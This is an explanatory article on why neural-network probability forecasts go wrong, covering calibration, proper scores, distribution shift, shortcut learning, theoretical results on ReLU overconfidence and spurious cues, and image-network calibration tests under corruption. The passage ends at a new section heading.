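# Unreliable neural-network predictions in high-stakes forecasting: overconfidence, brittleness and spurious correlation

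## Probability forecasts and the three ways they fail

A neural network is a computer model whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by fitting the model to past cases. In forecasting, each past case pairs what people knew beforehand (pressure maps, blood tests, a borrower's payment record) with what happened next. Given the same kind of information about a new case, the trained network returns a probability for each possible outcome. People now act on such forecasts of storms, illness, prices and political events.

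A neural network's probability forecasts can fail in three ways. The network can be overconfident, giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than past outcomes justify. It can be brittle, losing much of its accuracy after a change in the input or setting that should matter little. It can also rely on a spurious correlation, which held in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

### From scores to probabilities

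The last layer of a network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible outcome. Logits can be negative or positive and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For n outcomes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of outcome k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by their sum makes the results add up to 1. The network predicts the outcome with the largest probability, and that probability usually serves as the network's confidence (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

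Suppose a network produces a logit of 2 for "flood" and 0 for "no flood". The softmax gives flood a probability of 0.88. Double both logits and the probability becomes 0.98, with the same favourite and the same order. Nothing in the formula ties either figure to how often floods actually follow, so whether the output deserves the name "probability" is a question for data. (Logits can also keep growing as an input moves away from the training cases, for reasons that theory explains.)

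A probability lets the person who must act weigh the consequences of each possible mistake, whereas a yes-or-no forecast has somebody else's weighing built into it. A mayor might evacuate a town at a 10% chance of a flood, while a bank might lend at a 10% chance of default. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a surgical example. Surgeons removing an ovarian tumour choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, and a common recommendation is to choose the advanced one once the chance of malignancy reaches 10%. That means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. For a woman at 12%, a prediction of "benign" would probably be correct but would still lead to the wrong operation.

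All of this works only if 10% means 10%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events with a 70% forecast, about 70% happen. For a network that picks one outcome and attaches a confidence to it, Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted outcome, Y the actual one and P̂ the confidence. Overconfidence is a departure from this in one direction, towards the extremes. It includes stating 1% for events that happen 5% of the time, which in a disaster forecast may be the costlier half of the problem.

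Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single forecast of 0.7 always looks wrong, by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't, whereas ten forecasts of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of the events happen. One 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

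Discrimination, a separate property, is how well a forecast separates cases in which the event happens from cases in which it does not, regardless of the exact probabilities stated. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of events that a forecast correctly flags against the share of non-events that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

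AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from an ovarian-tumour model by 100 would not change its AUC, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The model's unaltered probabilities were also too low, though by less. Among 894 women whose data were not used to build it, 23% more had malignant tumours than the model predicted, even though its AUC was a strong 0.91.

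*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison that shows how much calibration matters for treatment. Researchers tested two models of ten-year heart risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But at the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so patients it placed at 20% developed heart disease at a lower rate than that.

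### A worked example

A forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, and 70 of them happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Each of the 70 events that happened adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each of the 30 that did not adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, and dividing by 100 events gives a score of 0.25. If the forecaster had said 70% each time, the total would have been 6.3 + 14.7 = 21, for a score of 0.21.

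The difference of 0.04 is exactly (0.9 − 0.7)². If events happen with frequency q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A score that is best on average when forecasters state their true probabilities is called a proper score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the Brier score to 1950 and a definition of proper scoring to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Another proper score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Engineers often train networks by minimising it. It penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A 99% forecast that fails gets 0.98 on the Brier score, where the worst possible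 is 1, and 4.6 on the log loss, which has no upper limit.

Brier scores depend on how common the event is. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 when the event happens half the time and about 0.01 when it happens one time in a hundred. A very low Brier score for a rare disaster may therefore reflect only the disaster's rarity.

A reliability diagram records the same overconfidence as a picture. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, then plots the average stated probability of each bin on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. The example gives a single point, at 0.9 across and 0.7 up, which is 0.2 below the line. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps and weights each bin by its share of the N forecasts:

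ECE = (n₁/N)·|observed₁ − stated₁| + (n₂/N)·|observed₂ − stated₂| + …

With all 100 forecasts in one bin, the ECE is 0.20. Forecasting 70% for every event would have brought it to zero. The AUC is 0.5 either way, because identical forecasts don't rank the events.

ECE can be zero even when the forecasts are wrong for particular groups. If 100 possible floods each get a 90% forecast and 90 happen, the ECE is zero. But if those 90 include all 50 in one valley and only 40 of the 50 in another, the forecast was too low for the first valley and too high for the second. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the expected Brier score into miscalibration, information that the forecast discarded, and uncertainty that the inputs could never have removed. The second term covers the error in the flood example. In the paper's own example, half the cases have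 a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, but the forecaster states 50% for all of them. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, yet its expected Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from discarded information and 0.09 from unavoidable uncertainty.

That is the same score as the overconfident forecaster's, but for a different fault. Recalibration, which uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's probabilities without retraining it, could turn the 90% forecasts into 70% and recover the 0.04. It could not help the forecaster who always states 50%, because it would change every forecast in the same way and so could not separate the two groups.

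*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful forecast, and that researchers should report expected proper scores instead of calibration measures. The constant 50% forecast shows that calibration isn't sufficient. The claim that it isn't necessary is also fair, since sharp discrimination can outweigh a moderate calibration error in the total score. But a doctor who treats patients at 20% risk needs to know how often the event occurs among patients given that forecast, and she can't learn that from a score averaged over all patients. The heart-risk comparison seems a good enough reason to report both calibration and expected proper scores.

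### When conditions change

Each of these measures describes only the data used to compute it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines three basic kinds of shift by which part of the joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of the outcome given any particular input does not. For example, a storm model trained on decades of cooler seas may have to forecast over water warmer than any in its training data. The physics is the same, but the network has no examples at those temperatures. Similarly, models trained on images from specific MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*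 (2025).

In label shift, the base rate of an outcome changes, but cases of each outcome look the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that prevention makes rarer without changing the signs that infected patients show. If a sign is four times as common in infected people as in others, a patient with the sign has an 80% chance of infection where half of those tested are infected, but a 31% chance where one in ten is. A network trained in the first setting and moved to the second would still predict 80%.

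Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In 2008, Google researchers found that searches about flu tracked the illness in a region, and they built a machine-learning model on that link. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the model was accurate at first but overpredicted flu by a factor of 2 by 2013, and Google quietly ended it in 2015. Google released few details, so the exact causes are unknown. The most likely explanation is that people's search habits changed, partly because Google had changed its own product. Pure concept drift is hard to detect because the inputs look the same as before, so forecasters can notice it only once the outcomes arrive.

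### Spurious cues, shortcuts, brittleness and leakage

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the outcome in the training data but may not elsewhere. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on such a cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it had learned location rather than shape, so it fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between the two.

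At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classifying by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test set from the same source could not have distinguished them, because all three would pass. For the same reason, a high score on held-out data from the same hospital or the same decades is weak evidence of whether a real forecasting model relies on shortcuts. This problem is called underspecification: many models fit the available data equally well but behave differently in use.

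Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a small change, whatever the cause. The National Academies describe a drone-racing system that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track. The system's training had not covered the new course, which could explain the loss without any one misleading cue.

Leakage is information in training or testing that would not be available when a real forecast is made. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a model that predicted high blood pressure using inputs that included the use of blood-pressure drugs. In forecasting, leakage is typically temporal. The test set contains cases from before the training period, so the model draws on data from after those cases occurred. One leaked variable can be enough to invalidate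 the test. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* deliberately kept a variable for the site of the pain, whose "no pain" value reveals the answer. The AUC was exactly 1.000, although the data support about 0.96 at best.

### How the failures connect, and what can reveal them

Overconfidence, brittleness and reliance on spurious cues are distinct failures. The forecaster in the worked example was overconfident even though the data had not shifted and it used no shortcut. A brittle model whose accuracy drops to 50% is still calibrated if its confidence also drops to 50%. Reliance on a spurious cue does no visible harm while the cue still predicts the outcome.

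The three failures can also occur together. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. If its confidence did not fall too, and a softmax does not ensure that it would, one spurious cue would have produced all three failures. Geirhos and colleagues argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning in this way. That seems right for many failures but not all, because a change in base rate can ruin calibration even when every cue is sound.

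Different kinds of evidence on these failures support different claims. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, but someone must still check that a working forecast system meets them. Experiments can establish a cause because the researcher changes one thing at a time, though usually on a task far simpler than forecasting hurricanes or patient outcomes. A hindcast is a forecast made now for a past date, using only what people knew before that date. It lets researchers test rare extremes without waiting decades for new ones, but the known outcome can leak into the model or the modeller's choices. Audits, such as external validation on patients from another hospital, measure performance under realistic conditions but often don't show why a model failed. Re-analysis can expose leakage in a published forecast when the data and code are available, but it can't give the error rate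 of a whole field unless the re-analysts chose a representative set of studies. Live tournaments protect best against leakage, since nobody can train on an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but they produce results slowly and include few of the rare disasters that matter most to risk assessors.

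## What theory proves about confidence and spurious cues

A softmax turns the gap between two logits into a probability, so a network becomes overconfident when the gap grows faster than the evidence for it. In one very common type of network, the gap provably keeps growing as inputs move away from the training data. Other proofs show why training can favour spurious cues over better ones, and how much error a shift in the data can cause.

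### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so its logits change linearly with the input. When a unit switches, the slope changes. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and its logits follow a single linear formula within each region.

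Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, built a proof on this fact. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it travels outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line can't leave a region and later return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for outcome k is

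zₖ = α·sₖ + bₖ

where the slope sₖ depends on the direction of travel and bₖ is a constant. Suppose outcome 1 has the largest slope. Its lead over every other outcome then grows in proportion to α. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z₁) gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(z₂ − z₁) + … + exp(zₙ − z₁))

Every exponential in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so p₁ tends to 1.

For example, if two outcomes have logits 2a and a, where a is the distance travelled, the top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−a)). That is 73% at a = 1, 99.3% at a = 5 and 99.995% at a = 10, even though the training data may include no cases beyond a = 1.

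The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two outcomes have identical slopes in the final region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine normal training violating this condition, unless the network's output were constant anyway. That seems right, since two long lists of trained weights would have to match exactly.

Near-certainty far from the data might be justified in some cases, such as a flood forecast when rainfall reaches ten times the record. But confidence approaches the same limit in almost every other direction, including toward combinations of readings that only a broken sensor would produce.

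Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, divides all the logits by one constant, so overconfidence still sets in, only further from the training data. With a constant of 2, the confidence in the example falls to 99.3% at a = 10 but is back at 99.995% by a = 20. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. Each unit in such a network responds to how close the input is to a training case, so far from the training data all the logits fade to zero and the probabilities become equal.

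The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but many real inputs, such as a pixel's brightness, have a fixed maximum. To measure how much scaling the effect requires, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise by a growing factor until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two sets of photographed objects. Most of the scaled images had pixels outside the permitted range, but after the researchers forced them back into it, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised the median factor in three of the four cases and left it at 9.9 in the other.

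For a forecaster, the main gap in the theorem is that it gives no distance at which confidence becomes extreme. It describes what happens as inputs go to infinity, and a sea one degree warmer than any in the training data is nowhere near that limit. The theorem is a reason to test a storm model on such a sea, but forecasters can't use it to predict the result.

The proof also doesn't cover large language models. It applies to fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units or a close variant. Language models are transformers, which multiply functions of the input together and repeatedly rescale the results, so their logits aren't piecewise linear. Their inputs are also word fragments from a fixed list, which can't be scaled up as the proof requires. Language models may still be overconfident on strange inputs, but that has to be tested by experiment.

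### Why training keeps enlarging the weights

Training can also make a network overconfident on familiar inputs. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize log loss, also called cross-entropy. With two outcomes, if the network's score for the correct one is higher by m, it gives that outcome a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). The loss is 0.127 for a lead of 2, 0.018 for a lead of 4 and 0.0003 for a lead of 8. It always falls as the lead grows but never reaches zero.

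If some setting of the weights gives the correct outcome the largest logit in every training case, the data are separable for that network. Each doubling of the last layer's weights and constants then doubles every lead and lowers every loss. No finite weights therefore minimise the total loss, and training keeps increasing them for as long as it runs. The increase slows because the gradient at a large lead m is roughly proportional to exp(−m), so the lead grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time.

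A large network can often fit every case in its training set, including the noisy ones. When it does, confidence near 100% is well calibrated on those cases. If the network gets only 90% of new cases right, the same confidence is far too high, but the training loss doesn't include those mistakes.

Training cases that contradict a spurious cue stop its weight from growing without limit. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses an idealised network with one unit and a cue that is wrong in a fixed share e of the training cases. If the unit has only this cue to use, its weight settles where the confidence is exactly 1 − e. The lead in log-odds at that point is log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 with 10% exceptions, 4.6 with 1% and 6.9 with 0.1%, and goes to infinity as e goes to zero.

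Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also creates a finite stopping point. Hein and colleagues say weight decay is well known to reduce overconfidence, but they used it in all of their networks, including the ones that reached 99.9% confidence on enlarged noise.

The argument probably matters less for pretraining a language model than for later stages of training. The same few words can be followed by many different words, so the pretraining text contains contradictory examples. Fine-tuning the model with many passes over a few thousand labelled forecasts brings back the conditions under which the weights keep growing.

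### What a Bayesian last layer can fix

Ordinary training keeps one value for each weight, as if there were no doubt about it. A Bayesian treatment keeps a distribution of plausible values and averages the predictions over it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that for two outcomes, doing this in the last layer is enough to fix overconfidence. Their method takes a trained network and puts a bell-shaped distribution around its final weights, which is wider for weights that the data determine less precisely.

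Averaging over the distribution replaces the lead m with approximately

m / √(1 + πv/8)

where v is the variance of the lead. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to distance squared. The top and bottom of the fraction then grow at the same rate, so the ratio settles at a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues show that the confidence in the limit is at most

1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √(πs²/8)))

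where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of average weights and s² is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

In the example with logits 2a and a, the lead is a. Suppose it comes from a single weight with an average of 1. The confidence then depends on that weight's standard deviation:

| Distance a | Single fixed weight | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
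| 1 | 73% | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 69% |
| Limit | 100% | 96% | 69% |

The bound can therefore be weak. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the network still approaches 96% confidence on inputs unlike its training data. A wider distribution lowers this limit, but it also lowers confidence near the data, where the evidence may be good. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width by rewarding accurate confidence on ordinary images and low confidence on random noise, so they had to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar input looks like.

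In their experiments, ordinary two-outcome networks had a mean confidence of at least 98.8% on noise enlarged 100 times, and the Bayesian last layer reduced this to between 51% and 68%. However, it also cut mean confidence on ordinary test images of two similar digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. The network almost certainly classified more than 79% of those digits correctly, which would make it underconfident on them.

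The proof doesn't extend to more than two outcomes, and results for those cases were mixed. On noise enlarged 2,000 times, the method lowered mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a network trained on ten kinds of photographed object, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for one trained on all ten digits. A more computationally demanding version that treated every layer as uncertain lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%.

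The method needs no retraining and took at most 34 seconds to fit in these tests. When there are two possible outcomes, it leaves the predicted outcome unchanged, which preserves accuracy but doesn't correct wrong forecasts. It responds to distance from the training data, so it may not help when a spurious cue fails on inputs that resemble that data.

### A calibrated model that fails when a cue breaks

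Suppose a forecaster has two cues for predicting an event that happens half the time. Cue C is right 80% of the time and will remain so. Cue S is right 95% of the time in the training data, but only because of how people collected the data. The two cues' errors are independent given the outcome.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible probabilities. C multiplies the odds of the outcome it indicates by 80/20 = 4, and S by 95/5 = 19. When the cues agree, the odds are 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, or 98.7%. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 for the outcome S indicates, or 82.6%. The optimal model therefore always predicts what S indicates, and C only adjusts its confidence. The model is 95% accurate and perfectly calibrated.

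Then the model moves to a place where S is right only half the time. Nothing else changes.

| | Share of cases in training | Confidence | Accuracy in training | Share of cases after the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 77% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 50% | 80% |
| Cues disagree | 23% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 50% | 20% |
| All cases | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 50% |

After the shift, mean confidence is still 91%, but accuracy is 50%. Using C alone would have given 80% accuracy. The Brier score rises from 0.04 to 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

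The model failed even though it was optimal for its training data. Temperature scaling with new outcomes could lower its mean confidence, but accuracy would remain at 50% because scaling never changes which outcome the model rates most likely. A larger network or training set would only bring the model closer to the same optimum.

### Why training favours the simpler cue

In the two-cue example, the model relied on S because S was more accurate. Training can also make a network rely on a spurious cue when a perfect one is available, if the spurious cue is easier to learn.

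LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The outcome depends only on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Together, these two numbers always predict the outcome correctly, but neither helps alone. The third number is the spurious cue, which matches the outcome except in a small share e of cases, and the remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers of weights and learns from fresh batches of cases by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss.

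At first all the weights are tiny. The spurious cue correlates with the outcome by itself, so every unit immediately receives a gradient towards using it. Only units that already combine the first two numbers in the right way receive a useful gradient towards the XOR rule. The weights on both features then grow by compounding, but the initial gradient towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d. Later, the network uses the spurious cue to predict most cases correctly by a large margin. The loss on those cases is then close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning. The cases where the cue is wrong still produce a gradient towards XOR, but there are too few of them for the network to learn it.

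After about as much training as it would need to learn XOR without a spurious cue, the network relies almost entirely on the cue. As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong.

The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions, e, shrinks towards zero as d grows (e must be much smaller than 1/log d). No full proof covers a fixed share of exceptions, but simulations with 100 inputs and ten units suggest a better outcome in that case. When exceptions were common enough, several units learned the XOR rule around step 500, while others kept the spurious cue. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised one-unit version, the weight on the true signal grows at a rate of 2e(1 − e)·log((1 − e)/e), which is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. A network trained on data with few exceptions may therefore need several times as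 much training to overcome the spurious cue.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reach a related conclusion with an argument that doesn't involve competition between features. Their inputs have a core part, which determines the outcome apart from random noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. In a picture of a boat, for example, the boat is the core and the blue water behind it is the spurious part. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and compute the covariance between the model's new output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

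Ordinary linear regression with more cases than features gives a spurious feature zero weight on average. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large squared weights as weight decay does, makes the model rely on the spurious feature. Splitting the weight between two correlated features can incur a lower penalty than putting it all on one, because weights of ½ and ½ have a sum of squares of ½, while weights of 1 and 0 have a sum of squares of 1. Suppose the core and spurious features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and their true weights are 1 and 0. With unlimited data, a penalty of 0.1 gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.23.

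Modellers usually choose the penalty that minimises error on held-out data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli prove that at this penalty the model relies on the spurious feature, and that a slightly larger penalty would increase the reliance, provided that cases sufficiently outnumber features and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variances. The model that scores best on familiar data can therefore do poorly when the core and spurious features vary independently. If outputs and outcomes both have mean 0 and variance 1, a reliance of 0.5 then guarantees a mean squared error of at least 0.27.

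Here, a spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as when all the pixels of a blue background brighten together. Bombari and Mondelli spread the background's variation more evenly across directions in photographs of boats and trucks, and the model relied on the background less.

They also study a wide network with a random first layer, where training adjusts only the last layer. This network behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when the modeller sets none, because the curvature of its activation functions has the same effect as a penalty. This may explain why an ordinary two-layer network in their experiments relied on colour to recognise digits even when it was trained with almost no penalty.

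Weight decay restrains confidence (see the section on weight growth), but over some range it can increase reliance on spurious features. The two results come from different settings (classification and regression), so it is an open question whether one network would show both effects.

Neither proof covers anything close to a large model. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a two-layer network with one true signal and one spurious cue, and they expect extending the analysis to even a third layer to be difficult. Bombari and Mondelli's main theorem assumes normally distributed data and a linear true relationship, and their result for wide networks excludes ReLUs. The proofs do show that even without bad luck or careless training, standard methods produce shortcuts in about the simplest settings where shortcuts could arise.

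### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a shift can hurt. For a model that chooses between two outcomes,

new error ≤ old error + D + J

The old error is the model's error rate in the setting where it was trained. Any two rules that the model could have learned disagree at some rate in each setting, and D is the largest change in that rate between settings for any pair. J is the lowest sum of old and new error that any one of these rules could achieve.

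To prove the bound, let h be the model and h* the rule that achieves J. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at a rate at most D higher than in the old setting, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and D gives the bound.

Suppose the model in the two-cue example could only have learned to follow C or to follow S. It follows S, so its error on the old cases is 5%. The cues disagreed in 23% of the old cases and disagree in 50% of the new ones, so D is 27 percentage points. Adding the errors on old and new cases gives 20% + 20% = 40% for following C and 5% + 50% = 55% for following S, so J is the smaller total, 40%. The bound is 5% + 27% + 40% = 72%, which is above the true error of 50% on the new cases.

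If C had instead fallen from 80% to 50% while S stayed at 95%, all four combinations of the two cues would again be equally common, and the cues would still disagree in half of the new cases. Nobody could distinguish the two situations by looking at the inputs. But the model would still be 95% accurate, J would be 10%, and the bound would be 42%.

A forecaster can estimate the old error from held-out training data, and D from new inputs before any outcomes arrive. Neither kind of data is enough to estimate J, because J depends on how the cues relate to outcomes in the new setting. Assuming that J is small means assuming that at least one learnable rule works in both settings.

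The bound holds for a two-outcome classifier of any size, including a large language model, but it is less informative for larger models. A sufficiently flexible model could learn two rules that agree on all the old cases and disagree on all the new ones. D then approaches 100 percentage points, and the bound rules nothing out. To find out which cue has stopped predicting the outcome, a forecaster with such a model needs either outcomes from the new setting or an understanding of why each cue originally went with the outcome.

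## Laboratory tests of confidence on shifted data

The proofs show that networks can become overconfident, but not how overconfident working networks are or how quickly they get worse as data shift. Researchers have mostly tested this on photographs, because they can blur or darken a picture by a chosen amount without changing what it shows. The older image networks in these tests were overconfident even on familiar data. Several newer ones are underconfident instead, so recalibrating them has a different effect when conditions shift.

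### The overconfident networks of 2017

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared two networks that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. The first, a five-layer network based on a 1998 design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. The second, a 110-layer network based on a 2016 design, was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165 because its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

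The experiments fit the earlier argument about growing weights. During part of one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them rose.

The remedy that Guo and colleagues proposed, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T, the temperature:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Temperature scaling divides the network's logits by a number T, which the modeller chooses to give the lowest log loss on held-out cases. Raising T lowers confidence, and T = 1 leaves it unchanged. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88% at T = 1, 73% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.5. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013.

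More flexible corrections did worse. Isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted probability using a fitted step function that never decreases, left the ECE at 0.050. Matrix scaling, which recombines all the logits, raised it to 0.255, probably because it overfit: it had more than 10,000 parameters to fit to 5,000 held-out images. All these methods rely on future cases coming from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

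### Corrupted data and deep ensembles

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs altered by 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew, whatever method they used. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under weak distortion, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew stronger. They also tested a network that predicted clicks on online advertisements, simulating a shift by randomly replacing some of its categorical inputs. In that test, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

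Deep ensembles performed best in most of the tests. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. Because the networks are all fitted to the same training cases, their predictions tend to match on similar inputs, but training constrains them much less on other inputs. If one network gives a flood a 99% probability and another gives it 1%, the average is a less confident 50%. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come only from its size.

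The study also tested two methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain, and both did worse than an ordinary network on shifted photographs. These methods differ from the Bayesian last layer of Kristiadi and colleagues, so the result doesn't contradict their proof. But it suggests that limiting confidence infinitely far from the training data may help little with a blurred photograph.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble can't help when all its members make the same mistake. In the earlier two-cue example, every well-trained member would rely on the spurious cue, so the ensemble would still be 91% confident and 50% accurate.

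### Newer networks that start out underconfident

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the best image networks of its time were better calibrated and more robust to shift than their predecessors, according to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025). The later paper tested whether this trend had continued by comparing six networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer represented older designs, and ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA represented newer ones, although even the newer ones date from 2022 and 2023.

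On familiar pictures, the newer networks were more accurate but had higher calibration errors because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate, with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate, with an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, but hardly changed Swin's.

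Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine because it is cautious. This is doubtful when doctors use a risk threshold to decide whether to act. When there are two possible outcomes, an underconfident network moves every probability towards 50%, so it overstates small risks and understates large ones. A patient whose true risk is 90% might be told it is 80%.

The researchers then used 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five came from applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five severities. The other two contained real photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A is a set of unusually hard pictures.

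All six networks became less accurate on corrupted pictures. The older networks' ECEs rose with the severity of the corruption, as in the 2019 tests, but the newer networks' ECEs fell. On ImageNet-V2, the older networks' ECEs rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, and the newer networks' ECEs fell by between 0.022 and 0.037.

Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both the older and newer networks. This made the older networks more overconfident, but moved the newer ones from underconfidence towards calibration. Some of the newer networks' apparent robustness therefore came from their initial underconfidence offsetting the effect of shift. But the gap between confidence and accuracy also changed less in the newer networks, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift.

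ImageNet-A exaggerates the contrast with ResNet, because it was built from pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified and Hekler and colleagues tested that same version. A network nearly always looks overconfident on pictures selected because it misclassified them.

### How recalibration can make things worse

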